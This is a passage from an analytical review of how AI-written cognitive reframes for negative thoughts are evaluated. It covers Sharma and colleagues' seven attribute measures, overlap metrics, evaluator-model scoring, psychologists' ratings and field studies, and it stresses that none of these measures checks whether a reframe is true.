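- Specificity means that the reframe is about this situation. "One hackathon doesn't define my failure as a programmer" is specific, whereas "I'm going to succeed" would fit almost any setback.
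- Readability separates "I'll do well in the future" from "I'm resolute in my ambition to succeed".

A reframe that scores higher on a criterion is not always better. Besides the warning about positivity, Sharma and colleagues note that a generic reframe may work well for a recurring thought, and that people differ in how complex a sentence they can comfortably read.

Accuracy is not one of the seven. Rationality comes closest, since a reframe that rests on unrealistic assumptions should score badly.

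### Readability, positivity and empathy

The readability measure is the Coleman-Liau Index, a formula from 1975:

CLI = 0.0588 L − 0.296 S − 15.8

L is the average number of letters per 100 words, and S is the average number of sentences per 100 words. The result approximates the US school grade a reader needs, so a higher number means harder text. "I'll do well in the future" has 20 letters in 6 words and scores about −1. "I'm resolute in my ambition to succeed" has 31 letters in 7 words and scores 6.0. The index ranks the two correctly, but one word can change a single sentence's score a lot. Replacing "succeed" with "win" lowers the second score from 6.0 to 2.7. The index also doesn't measure meaning, so scrambling the words of a sentence leaves its score unchanged.

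Sharma and colleagues measure positivity with a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. They built it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained it on tweets. Because its only input is the reframe, it measures how positive the wording is, not whether the situation justifies it. The promise to win every future hackathon should therefore score very well.

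Empathy is measured with another RoBERTa classifier, which the team had built earlier to rate mental health conversations from 0 to 6. The rating covers three ways of expressing empathy: reacting with emotion, showing an understanding of the other person's feelings, and exploring them further. The team trained the classifier further on 300 reframes labelled by one member with expertise in empathy, so the score depends in part on that person's judgment. An empathic opening also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reframe is reasonable. For example, "It's okay to feel disappointed, because the judges had it in for me" acknowledges the feeling but then makes an accusation that may be baseless.

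### Specificity, actionability and thinking traps

Specificity is the similarity between the reframe R and the person's own text, the situation S joined to the thought T:

specificity = cos(emb(R), emb(S ⊕ T))

Here emb stands for a text's embedding, and the cosine is the same measure used to pick examples for GPT-3's prompt. "I'm going to succeed" has little in common with a story about a hackathon, so it should score low. Because the measure rewards staying on topic, the highest possible score, exactly 1, goes to a "reframe" that repeats the situation and the negative thought word for word.

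Actionability has two parts:

actionability(R) = contains_action(R) + next_action_coherence(R)

For the first part, GPT-3 is given ten worked examples followed by the reframe. It either extracts an action from the reframe or outputs that there is none, which is scored as 1 or 0 respectively. In one example, someone wants to look for a bank card in several places before drawing conclusions, and the extracted action is to check for the card.

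The second part handles reframes that name no action but are still easy to act on. GPT-3 suggests five things the person could do next, based on the reframe. A program embeds the five suggestions and averages the cosine similarity of every pair. This assumes that clearer reframes lead to more similar suggestions.

Suppose the reframe is "I'll ask her what to change", and GPT-3's suggestions are all about preparing for that conversation, with an average cosine of 0.8. The score is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A reframe with no action and scattered suggestions might score 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Because the average cosine can't exceed 1, a reframe that contains any action will almost always score higher than one that doesn't.

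The formula doesn't measure whether the action is wise. "I'll quit my degree tomorrow" would probably score well, because it names one concrete step and the likely next steps (telling the tutor, filling in the form) are coherent. A reframe scores lower if it opens up several quite different options, even though those may be just what a stuck person needs.

To measure whether a reframe addresses thinking traps, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the practitioners' labels. Given the situation, the thought and the reframe, the model lists which of 13 traps the reframe addresses. This measure uses more information than most of the others, but it still depends on the assumption that the thought is distorted. In one standard example of catastrophizing, a person's boss asks for a few minutes to talk, and the person concludes "I'm going to get fired!" If the company really is about to fire this person,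 the reframe "I can't predict the future" still addresses the trap but prepares them poorly for the meeting.

### Rationality as reasoning strength

The rationality measure is the most ambitious. Sharma and colleagues call what it computes reasoning strength, and they break it into two questions: what might be the reasoning behind the reframe, and are those reasons sound? The formula is recursive, which means that it uses itself:

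RS(S, T, R) = P(R = sound | S, T) × E[RS(S, T, r), r ∼ sup] − P(R = flawed | S, T) × E[RS(S, T, r), r ∼ ref]

RS is reasoning strength, P is a probability and E is an average. The average in the first term runs over reasons r that support the reframe (sup), and the average in the second runs over reasons that refute it (ref). GPT-3 supplies all the ingredients:

1. GPT-3 receives the situation, the thought, the reframe and the words "This reframed thought is". The probability that it continues with "sound" is P(sound), and the probability that it continues with "flawed" is P(flawed).
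2. It writes three reasons why the reframe is sound and three why it is flawed, following ten examples that the team designed with mental health experts.
3. Each reason then takes the place of the reframe, and the first two steps start again. A reason that itself has good reasons behind it counts for more.

Every reason needs further reasons, so the team limits the tree to a depth of 3. If all three levels hold reasons, GPT-3 writes 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 of them to score one reframe. The recursive formula can't give the strength of the reasons at the bottom, because they have no reasons beneath them. They need a simpler value, and the obvious candidate is P(sound) − P(flawed).

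Here is one step with invented numbers. GPT-3 gives "sound" a probability of 0.7 and "flawed" 0.3. The three supporting reasons have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. The three refuting reasons have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.5. Then

RS = 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.56 − 0.15 = 0.41

If the objections are bad enough that their average strength is negative, say −0.4, the second term becomes positive and RS rises to 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68. That seems right, since a claim looks better when even its best objections fail.

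The weights are more troubling, because objections count for less when GPT-3's first impression of the reframe is favorable. Suppose GPT-3 initially gives "sound" 0.95 and "flawed" 0.05. Even very strong objections, at 0.9, then subtract only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the reframe ends up at about 0.72.

The same model also writes the cases for and against the reframe, using only the stated situation. In Reframe B from the earlier example, the user calls their removal from a project "a staffing decision". GPT-3 could well write that the manager might have been unhappy with the user's work, which would rightly lower the score, but it can only raise this as a possibility. A user who missed three deadlines and a user whose whole team was reshuffled may type the same situation and thought. S, T and R would then be identical, and so would the expected score, even though B is false for the first user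 and true for the second.

An empty statement can also score well on reasoning strength. "Somebody has to lose a hackathon" is easy to support and hard to refute, but it would barely help the disappointed programmer.

### How closely the measures match practitioners' judgements

Sharma and colleagues checked each measure against the trap labels and pairwise comparisons that practitioners made when they wrote the dataset's reframes. The instructions discouraged practitioners from answering that the two reframes in a pair were similar.

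| Attribute | Correlation with practitioners | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing thinking traps | 0.680 | 46% |
| Actionability | 0.647 | 42% |
| Empathy | 0.575 | 33% |
| Positivity | 0.550 | 30% |
| Rationality | 0.448 | 20% |
| Specificity | 0.427 | 18% |
| Readability | 0.331 | 11% |

These are Pearson correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows the correlation squared, which is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other explains. For rationality, 0.448² is about 0.20, so a linear fit to the computed score leaves about 80% of the variation in the practitioners' judgements unexplained. If both scores followed bell curves, the measure and a practitioner would put two random reframes in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

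Part of the missing 80% may be noise in the human judgements, because two decent reframes are often hard to rank. The rest is the part of what practitioners mean by "rational" that reasoning strength doesn't measure.

The correlations are also reported to three decimals but are less precise than that. The correlation for readability, 0.331, reached only the weakest of the paper's three significance levels. With 300 pairs of reframes, it would easily have passed the strictest. The check therefore seems to have covered fewer than a hundred items. If so, the true correlation for rationality could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

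A higher correlation would still not make rationality a measure of accuracy, because the practitioners didn't know the facts either. Their instructions included an example in which a boss walks past without saying hello. One sample response is that there is no way of knowing what the boss was thinking, and another is "They must not have noticed me". A practitioner can tell that the first response claims less than the second, but not whether the boss noticed the person. Many of the situations came from crowdworkers, and some of those were hypothetical, with no facts to check.

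The comparison is also limited because a trained clinician wrote both reframes in each pair and was trying to write good ones. The correlations therefore describe how well the measures sort reasonable reframes, not odd texts like those in the examples above, such as a copy of the original thought.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Most studies also report the overlap scores that appeared in the previous section. These scores come from machine translation and summarization, where a good output should resemble a human-written reference.

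- BLEU looks at how much of the output turns up in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short.
- ROUGE was designed to count in the other direction, asking how much of the reference turns up in the output. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.
- BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, using embeddings, so that "film" can match "movie".

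Suppose the reference reframe for the hackathon is "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure". The balanced reframe "I may or may not succeed, but I'll keep trying" shares no words with it, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0. "Just losing one hackathon does define my failure" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.875, even though it restates the despair the reframe was meant to relieve.

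Comparison with a reference suits reframing less well than translation, because a negative thought can have dozens of good reframes and the reference is only one of them. *Change My Frame* (2024), a study of reframing on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, concludes that surface similarity doesn't fully suit a task that has to preserve meaning but allows new content. It finds BERTScore somewhat more tolerant of rewording, and suggests measures like Sharma's attributes for a fuller evaluation. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly against BLEU and ROUGE, and instead have a language model score four qualities of each reframe.

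Sharma and colleagues reported overlap scores beside the helpfulness ratings of three practitioners, so the two are easy to compare:

| Method | BLEU | BERTScore | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, five most similar examples | 27.8 | 88.6 | 4.11 |
| GPT-3, five random examples | 25.0 | 88.3 | 3.98 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 24.9 | 87.2 | 3.30 |
| BART trained on #stressed tweets | 24.4 | 87.6 | 2.40 |
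| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 22.5 | 86.3 | 3.21 |
| Most similar stored reframe, unchanged | 21.6 | 86.7 | 3.14 |

BLEU ranks five of the six methods in the same order as the practitioners did. The exception is the BART model, which beat two methods on BLEU and three on BERTScore but came last on helpfulness. The gaps between BLEU scores also don't match the gaps in helpfulness, since T5 and the second GPT-3 method are 0.1 points apart on BLEU and 0.68 apart on helpfulness. An average over many reframes can rank systems fairly well but be a poor guide to the quality of any single reframe.

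Another problem with BERTScore is that good and irrelevant reframes score within a narrow part of its scale. In the results of Ziems and colleagues, a baseline that answered each tweet with a random reframe of another tweet scored 84.8, while their best model scored 89.6. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the reframing data also scored 89.6, although human raters gave it one of the lowest scores for keeping the tweet's meaning.

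Researchers know about these weaknesses and mostly respond by adding more scores. Goel and colleagues point out that BLEU doesn't always track human judgements of similarity, so they add BLEURT. They use both scores to measure content preservation, and separately measure transfer strength, or how well negative sentiment became positive. *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization* (2024) keeps BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore and adds a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence is a positive reframe of another. The classifier is right about 97% of the time on human-written references, so it is good at recognising that a reframe has taken place, but this is much easier than judging the reframe's quality.

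### Meaning preservation and genuineness

Ziems and colleagues asked people to rate reframes for positivity and fluency, which were standard criteria in research on rewriting sentiment, and for meaning preservation, which they added specifically for their task. Meaning preservation has the same weaknesses as the rule against contradicting the tweet. It penalizes a reframe for changing a harsh judgement that ought to change, and it permits claims that the tweet neither supports nor rules out.

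Genuineness is a rating of how likely someone in the situation would be to say the reframe. It was used to check the crowdworkers' reframes but not the models'. Reframes that used impermanence scored highest, at 4.03, and those that used neutralizing scored lowest, at 3.53. A forced or saccharine reframe should score poorly, so the rating guards against one kind of false positivity. But an untrue reframe may still score well, because people in trouble often tell themselves comforting things that aren't true, and a rater may correctly judge that someone would say them.

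### Descriptions instead of formulas

Since about 2024 it has become common to describe a criterion in words and have a capable language model, called an evaluator model, assign the score. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *CRISP*, a collection of 22,063 conversations in which GPT-4o plays both therapist and client. GPT-4o also graded the conversations from 1 to 5. It scored the therapist on five of Sharma's attributes (specificity, empathy, rationality, positivity and actionability), but not on thinking traps or readability. Further criteria covered how realistic the client was and whether the whole conversation followed good practice.

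Written descriptions can fix some of the faults of the formulas. Under the description of positivity, a good reframe balances realistic optimism and "toxic positivity" and acknowledges the difficulty. The tweet classifier does not account for excessive positivity. Under the description of rationality, a good reframe systematically examines the evidence for and against the thought, as in Beck's model. However, the score now depends on how GPT-4o interprets a few sentences, and there is no calculation to inspect.

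Averaging the scores can let a conversation through despite a very low score on one criterion. Zhou and colleagues averaged the five therapist scores and removed a conversation if this average, or the average for either of the other two sets of criteria, was below 3.5. A therapist who scores 1 for rationality, 5 for empathy and 4 for the other three criteria averages 3.6, which is above the cutoff. Such cases may be rare, since human experts passed 95 of 100 conversations sampled from those that remained.

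As in SocraticReframe, the model made up the client's evidence. The starting situations came from summaries of real posts, but GPT-4o wrote the client's answers and then graded how rational the conversation was.

### What each study asks its raters

Only Zhan and colleagues, who wrote the constitutions for reappraisal, use a criterion called factuality. Clinical psychologists marked each response as factually consistent with the Reddit post, consistent apart from a minor error, or inconsistent. This let them identify responses that got the post wrong or added things that weren't in it. They had only the post to check against, so they couldn't tell when a response agreed with a misleading post.

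The visitors to the Mental Health America website who took part in Sharma's field study had lived through the situations they described and could remember what they had left out. They were asked whether the reframe was relatable, helpful and memorable, but not whether it was true.

| Study | Criteria | Does any criterion ask about truth? | What the rater has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziems and colleagues | Meaning preservation, positivity, fluency; genuineness for human-written reframes | No, but contradicting the tweet lowers the meaning score | The tweet and the reframe |
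| Maddela and colleagues, data collection | Removes the trap, doesn't contradict the source | Only as lack of contradiction | An invented persona, the trap, the thought and the reframes |
| Sharma and colleagues, attributes | The seven attributes | Partly: rationality asks whether the reasons are sound | The situation and thought, or for some computed measures only the reframe |
| Sharma and colleagues, practitioners' ratings of models | Relatability, helpfulness | No | The written test case and the reframe |
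| Sharma and colleagues, field study | Relatability, helpfulness, memorability | No, though people may not relate to what they know is false | Their own knowledge of what happened |
| Zhan and colleagues | Alignment with the constitution, empathy, harmfulness, factuality | Yes, as consistency with the post | The Reddit post and the aim of the reappraisal |
| Goel and colleagues, automatic scores | Transfer strength, content preservation | No | Texts only; a program does the scoring |
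| Zhou and colleagues, CRISP | Five of Sharma's attributes, realism of the client, good practice | Partly, through rationality | A conversation that GPT-4o wrote |
| Zhou and colleagues, attributional style | Shift in explanation, catastrophizing, coherence, coping | No, though exaggeration lowers the score | Texts only; an evaluator model does the scoring |

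## How clinicians and other raters judge model reframes

Automatic scoring takes little effort, but researchers still ask people to judge the quality of reframes. The raters have included psychologists, mental health practitioners, paid members of the public and sometimes the person who was in the situation. They have mostly rated language models' reframes favourably. But most raters had only a short written account of the situation, so they could check a reframe against that account but not against what had happened.

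### Psychologists rate guided and unguided models

Zhan and colleagues, who wrote the constitutions for reappraisal, hired four psychologists through the freelancing site Upwork. All four had a master's degree or a doctorate, and they had to qualify and then train on examples that the team had already scored. They rated 225 responses to Reddit posts:

- 184 came from the three models, in reply to 22 posts.
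- 21 were the most upvoted Reddit comments on their posts.
- 20 were by a member of the team, a doctoral student in psychology, who wrote them to show how the reappraisal strategies should be used.

Two psychologists rated each response, with the human and model responses mixed together. Each rater saw the post, the response and the aim of the reappraisal, such as changing how responsible the post's writer feels. The rater scored how well the response followed the constitution for that aim (1 to 10) and how empathetic it was (1 to 5), and marked whether it was harmful.

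The last question on the form was "Is the reappraisal response factually consistent with the post?" Raters had to check whether the response described the post accurately or misrepresented or invented some of its content, and they could answer yes (1 point), minor error (0.5) or no (0). The instruction sheet has "rationale" in place of "reappraisal response", apparently a mistake, since the explanation below the question is about the response.

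The table gives the average scores. "Guided" means the model first identified the person's appraisal and then followed the constitutions, either for one dimension or for all six in turn.

| Source of the response | Alignment (1–10) | Empathy (1–5) | Harmful | Factuality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 2.75 | 2.00 | 39% | 0.62 |
| Psychology student | 5.79 | 3.79 | 0% | 0.95 |
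| GPT-4 Turbo, generic prompt | 3.88 | 3.31 | 0% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, guided, one dimension | 7.12 | 3.50 | 6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, guided, all six | 8.31 | 4.25 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2, generic prompt | 6.25 | 3.88 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Llama 2, guided, one dimension | 7.69 | 3.81 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Llama 2, guided, all six | 6.44 | 3.25 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, generic prompt | 4.36 | 2.86 | 7% | 0.96 |
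| Mistral, guided, one dimension | 6.71 | 2.79 | 0% | 0.82 |
| Mistral, guided, all six | 5.71 | 3.14 | 0% | 0.79 |

The constitutions account for most of the gain in alignment. When GPT-4 Turbo identified the appraisal but had no constitution to follow, it scored only about 5. For the two smaller models, identifying the appraisal first sometimes lowered their scores. Mistral scored 7.43 for alignment when it worked through all six constitutions without that step, and 5.71 with it. Llama's factuality fell from 1.00 to 0.84 in the same comparison. This may be because the extra step triples the number of calls to the model, which gives a weaker model more chances to make a mistake and carry it forward.

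The alignment scores favour the guided models because the raters checked for the same principles that those models were given in their prompts. Reddit commenters had never seen the principles, so their score of 2.75 is unsurprising. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion also directly measures how well a model follows instructions. The significance tests favour the guided models too. They compare each method with a baseline in which the model keeps revising its answer without guidance, and Llama scored lower with this baseline (4.31) than with a single generic prompt (6.25). Llama's guided score of 7.69 is 3.4 points above the baseline but only 1.4 above the generic prompt.

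Empathy is a fairer comparison, and GPT-4 Turbo's best method scored higher on it than the student, 4.25 to 3.79. The psychologists gave lower scores to responses that were blunt or distant, or that failed to validate the writer's feelings. The models also used more predictable wording than the human writers, and Zhan and colleagues think this familiar phrasing may partly explain the models' higher ratings.

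Each score in the table rests on only about eight responses and sixteen ratings, because the 184 model responses cover 24 combinations of model and method. If one rater changes one answer from "yes" to "no", the factuality score drops by about 0.06, which is the whole difference between GPT-4 Turbo's guided scores of 0.94 and 1.00. The 6% harm rate also represents one rater objecting to one response. The evidence that guidance makes models more factual is therefore weak.

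The gap between the models and the Reddit comments is much too large to be an accident of this kind. The psychologists judged the comments harmful 39% of the time, often because they could make the writer more anxious or because they dismissed professional help. Other Reddit users had voted these comments to the top. Some had only two votes, one of which Reddit gives automatically, so this is a weak measure of popularity, but the psychologists and the voters were clearly judging the comments by different criteria.

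### What an expert can check

A psychologist who has read a user's post carefully can tell when a model's response misunderstands the post or assumes something it doesn't support. One Reddit user was in despair because someone had misled their mother, apparently about Covid vaccines. A model replied that the user seemed distressed by "your mother's COVID-19 struggles", which misses the point of the post. Another user complained that relatives tried to control and criticize decisions that didn't affect them. The model suggested, without any support in the post, that the relatives might be acting out of love and concern and that the user was misinterpreting this as criticism.

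A careful rater can compare each claim in a reframe with the person's account and tell whether the account states it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If the account doesn't mention the claim, the rater can mark it as unsupported but can't tell from the text whether it is true.

Reframe B, "this was a staffing decision", is an unsupported claim of this kind, and a psychologist could object to it whether or not it was true. If the user had also mentioned, truthfully, that the company was reorganizing, but had still left out the warning, B would look like a reasonable reading of the account. A careful rater might then give it full marks for factuality. The instructions to the psychologists count "omissions" as minor errors, but this applies only to omissions in the response, so raters can't penalize a response for ignoring something the user never mentioned.

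Clinical training helps raters judge whether a claim is plausible in general, because they know what is common. The writer of one Reddit post had been in therapy twice a week for almost two years. Their anxiety got worse as they realized how chaotic their childhood had been, and they wondered if they were doing therapy wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, revising its answer without the constitutions, called the anxiety "a sign of moving forward, not a mistake". The psychology student asked whether the therapist was using approaches the person hadn't requested, and suggested that it might be time to find a new therapist.

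Both answers fit the post, because therapy can be upsetting when it turns to painful memories, and some therapy doesn't work. To decide which explanation applies to this person, a clinician would need to know what happens in the sessions and whether anything else in the person's life has improved. The model's answer is more comforting, but if the therapy is failing, that answer could lead the person to stay in it for another year.

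### How far the raters agree, and whether GPT-4 agrees with them

Zhan and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the responses on the four criteria, using instructions adapted from the psychologists' own, and compared its scores with theirs. They measured agreement on the two scales with Krippendorff's alpha, as Maddela and colleagues did. For the other two questions they used Randolph's kappa, which suits data in which nearly everyone gives the same answer. As with alpha, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

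| Criterion | Measure | Psychologists with each other | GPT-4 with psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Alpha | 0.453 | 0.211 |
| Empathy | Alpha | 0.400 | 0.310 |
| Harmfulness | Kappa | 0.824 | 0.874 |
| Factuality | Kappa | 0.538 | 0.458 |

With three possible answers, a kappa of 0.538 means that two psychologists gave the same answer to the factuality question about 69% of the time. GPT-4 and a psychologist gave the same answer about 64% of the time. Since most answers were "yes", many of these matches must be cases where neither rater saw a problem. The psychologists disagreed fairly often even with the post in front of them, perhaps because they drew the line differently between a harmless inference and an invented fact. For example, one reader might see "You've tried your best" as ordinary kindness, while another might see it as an unsupported claim.

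Zhan and colleagues describe GPT-4's overall agreement with the psychologists as moderate. That description fits factuality but overstates the agreement on alignment, where 0.211 is less than half of the psychologists' agreement with each other. This is partly because GPT-4 rated alignment more leniently, giving the student's 20 responses an average of 7.50, while the psychologists gave them 5.79. On factuality, GPT-4 rated the same responses lower than the psychologists did, with 0.80 against 0.95. An evaluator model with a constant bias can still rank methods correctly, but a cutoff such as "keep everything above 7" would let through responses that the psychologists would reject.

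GPT-4 and the psychologists also had the same information, so when both rate a response as factual, they agree only that it matches the post. A newer evaluator model might read the post more carefully and score responses more like the experts do, but it would have no more information about what the writer had left out.

### Practitioners rate helpfulness and relatability

The three practitioners in the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues judged whether a reframe would help someone overcome the negative thought. The system built on clinicians' examples scored highest, with 4.11 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.10 for relatability. The BART model trained on #stressed tweets scored lowest for helpfulness, with 2.40.

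Even reframes that clinicians had written for the most similar stored example scored higher, at 3.14. A sensible reframe of someone else's problem was apparently more useful than a positive rewrite of the person's own thought.

The ranking was different for relatability. BART came third of the six, at 2.67, ahead of the secondhand reframes (2.58) and two models that the team had fine-tuned on reframing data (2.51 and 2.49). Sharma and colleagues conclude that reframing based on positivity alone may be neither very relatable nor very helpful, but their scores support the claim about helpfulness better than the one about relatability. BART tends to repeat much of the original text, which may have raised its relatability score, because people can easily identify with a sentence that is mostly their own.

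Even the best system scored a full point lower on relatability than on helpfulness. To rate relatability, the practitioners had to imagine being the person who wrote the thought, but they knew only the written situation and the thought itself. If someone thinks "I'm bad at my job" after a warning from their manager, a reframe that ignores the warning will probably feel false to them, even if it seems sensible to a practitioner who doesn't know about the warning. Such missing facts may be one reason the practitioners were more cautious about relatability.

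The comparison did not include clinicians' own reframes of the same cases, so a score of 4.11 doesn't show that the model was as good as a clinician.

### GPT-4 against trained members of the public

In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared models with people in four studies with 3,740 participants. In the first study, people and GPT-4 learned how to reappraise and then reappraised short invented scenes (vignettes). One vignette reads, "My roommate laughed at my first attempt at cooking. I feel incompetent." A participant answered that it was a first attempt and that it's okay to make mistakes.

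*Data-driven classification of interpersonal reappraisals reveals eight distinct reappraisal strategies*, by Herderich, Li and Goldenberg, reports that other participants, who had received the same training as the writers, rated the reappraisals on seven-point scales for effectiveness, empathy, novelty and specificity. In the first version of the study, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, 1,744 raters judged 4,195 reappraisals, and GPT-4 beat the 601 human writers on three of the four scales. The exception was specificity, where The Decoder's *GPT-4 can outperform humans at reframing negative situations, study finds* reports no significant difference.

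As with the invented surf audition, there were no facts beyond the vignette for a rater to know. If a writer explains the roommate's laughter as affectionate, a rater can find the reappraisal effective, kind and original, but none of the four scales measures whether there is any reason to believe it. A writer could even score higher on novelty for an explanation that the vignette doesn't suggest.

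Li and colleagues tested whether the human writers did worse than GPT-4 because they weren't trying hard. They offered new participants bonuses ranging from nothing to 150% of the standard payment. The bonuses led people to spend more time on their reappraisals but did not narrow the gap with GPT-4. They conclude that the gap reflects a difference in skill, not effort.

That seems right for these participants, who were residents of the United States and Britain recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers. Ten extra minutes can't replace years of practice. For the same reason, the result doesn't tell us how GPT-4 would compare with a therapist. Skill here also means writing something that a stranger rates highly, whereas a therapist's skill lies largely in asking questions before offering a reframe, which a two-sentence vignette doesn't allow.

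### What raters reward in the text

The team then looked for features of the text that might explain GPT-4's lead. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's reappraisals did better when they were closer in meaning to the vignette, while the human ones did better when they were further from it. GPT-4 seemed to succeed by attending to details, and people by generalizing.

The later accounts of the project don't support this contrast. *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary on Herderich's website, reports that the two groups' reappraisals were equally close to the vignettes and that closeness predicted success overall. It also reports that GPT-4 used more complex language, which predicted quality only weakly, and that people who chose the same words as GPT-4 received better ratings. The safest conclusion is that raters tend to like reappraisals that stick to the situation, whoever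 wrote them. Like the specificity measure in the previous section, closeness to the situation doesn't guarantee that a reappraisal is accurate.

Another study, the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*, found that practical advice mattered more than acknowledging feelings. Model messages seemed more supportive than human ones in situations involving anger or fear, and equally supportive for sadness. Adding or removing a phrase such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" did not change how helpful the messages were. Clear, usable suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a next step, improved the results for both human and model messages.

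Ratings also depend on whether the rater thinks a reframe comes from a human or an AI. When Li and colleagues labelled reappraisals as the work of an AI, participants thought them less effective, although they still rated GPT-4's higher than those by human writers. *Managing Anger* (2026) found a similar penalty in a preregistered experiment. Its 1,208 participants recalled an event at work that had made them angry, then talked to a partner they believed was either a human or an AI. The penalty was smaller when the partner also validated their feelings. Validation made no difference in the Manchester study, but the two results are compatible if validation mainly helps to overcome distrust of an AI and adds little to a message that people already accept.

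The participants in *Managing Anger* were better placed to judge accuracy than any psychologist or practitioner described above, because they had been at the event. So were the participants in one of Li and colleagues' studies, who shared a negative situation of their own with a person or with GPT-4 in real time and then rated the reappraisal they received. GPT-4's reappraisals were rated higher there too, which makes it unlikely that its success was due only to invented vignettes and uninvolved raters.

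An angry employee has usually heard only one side of the quarrel, and someone who has just been hurt may not judge their own part in it impartially. The ratings reported from the live study are for effectiveness, empathy and novelty. A participant told that a colleague's rudeness "was about his stress, not about you" could sincerely rate the reframe highly on all three and still not know why the colleague was rude.

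## Field experiments with people seeking help online

Sharma and colleagues also ran two studies in which people judged reframes of their own thoughts, whereas most of the raters in the previous section judged reframes of situations they had only read about. Both studies ran on the Mental Health America website, where most visitors come to take a screening test for a mental illness. Visitors who chose to use a reframing tool could agree to take part in the research. They weren't paid, so they probably used the tool because they wanted help with a thought.

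Mental Health America offered the tool because, according to its *Do-it-yourself tools*, young people in particular struggled to learn reframing when they had to come up with reframes alone. The organisation hoped an AI assistant would make them less likely to give up.

### Choosing between versions of a reframe

The first study, published in 2023, lasted a month and had 2,067 adult participants. Each of them described a negative thought and a recent situation behind it, and GPT-3 wrote reframes in the manner of the clinicians' examples. One of the study's two experiments tested which kinds of reframe people choose:

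1. The model wrote one reframe.
2. A program picked one of the seven attributes at random, such as empathy.
3. The model wrote two more versions, one with more of that attribute and one with less.
4. The participant saw the versions in random order and selected the one they found most relatable, helpful and memorable.

If an attribute made no difference, people would choose each of the three versions about a third of the time. For three attributes, Sharma and colleagues found clear departures from this:

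| Attribute | Chose the version with the most | Chose the version with the least |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| Positivity | 29.6% | 38.3% |

The rest chose the version in between. For readability, the middle version did best, ahead of both very simple and very complex wording.

This comparison is the strongest evidence in either study about what people want from a reframe. Each person compared versions written for the same thought, and the attribute that varied was chosen at random, so differences between people or their problems can't explain the results. However, the versions probably differed in more than that attribute. Participants also answered three questions with a single choice, so someone who found one version more helpful and another more memorable had to weigh the two.

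### How far the result on positivity reaches

Participants chose the least positive reframe more often than the most positive one, even though they were struggling and had come for help. They were not just picking whatever sounded nicest, which is one worry about letting users choose. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a very positive thought may be hard to adopt for someone who is already upset. The result gives designers reason to doubt that constantly cheerful reframes will appeal to users.

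The preference was moderate, since three in ten people still chose the most positive version. The paper calls the less popular reframes "overly positive", but the experiment only ranked the three versions of each reframe against each other, so all three could have been restrained or very positive.

The result covers falsehoods that are obvious from their tone, like the promise to win every future hackathon. Many pleasing falsehoods have a different tone. Take the invented user whose manager moved them off a project after three missed deadlines and a warning. They might be glad to read any of these:

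- A calm but false explanation, such as "this was a staffing decision", which is hardly cheerful.
- Sympathy that accepts a one-sided account. "Anyone would be hurt by such unfair treatment" is warm without being positive, and it takes for granted that the manager was unfair.
- Blame for someone else. "She feels threatened by me" is a bleak thing to think about a manager, but easier to accept than "I missed three deadlines".
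- An invented detail. "They need me for the next launch" is only mildly positive and sounds specific.

The attributes that participants preferred could also make a false reframe more appealing. Reframe B is empathic because it starts by acknowledging the hurt, and specific because it is about this particular move. Participants never had to choose between an accurate reframe and a pleasing false one, so the experiment doesn't show which they would pick.

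### Rating a single reframe

In the other experiment, each participant saw only one reframe and rated it from 1 to 5 for relatability, helpfulness and memorability. The researchers then scored the reframes on the seven attributes. For each attribute, they compared the ratings of the top quarter of reframes with those of the bottom quarter. (For thinking traps, they compared reframes that addressed a trap with reframes that didn't.) They reported these differences:

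| Attribute | Rating | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Relatability | 3.91 | 3.53 |
| Addresses thinking traps | Helpfulness | 3.39 | 3.19 |
| Actionability | Helpfulness | 3.41 | 3.20 |
| Specificity | Helpfulness | 3.42 | 3.12 |
| Actionability | Memorability | 3.67 | 3.40 |
| Specificity | Memorability | 3.70 | 3.48 |

The rationality result suggests that people find well-reasoned reframes easier to accept. Sharma and colleagues think this is because such reframes make fewer unrealistic assumptions. However, the study did not randomly assign people to receive more or less rational reframes. The top and bottom quarters contain different people with different problems, and someone with a simple problem may both get a more rational reframe and find it easier to believe. The specificity result is also hard to interpret, because the score measures how closely the reframe resembles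 the person's own text and so depends partly on what they wrote. People who describe their situation carefully may also be more ready to work on it.

The rationality result also seems to rest on few people. It was significant at the 5% level but apparently not at the 1% level. If the ratings varied as much as those in the later study, that level of significance would imply only about 70 to 130 ratings in each quarter. Seven attributes and three outcomes allow 21 comparisons, and about one of them would reach the 5% level by chance.

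Even if the link is real, GPT-3 generated the rationality score based on the stated situation. The result is therefore equally consistent with people recognising reframes that are true and with people believing reframes that have plausible reasons behind them.

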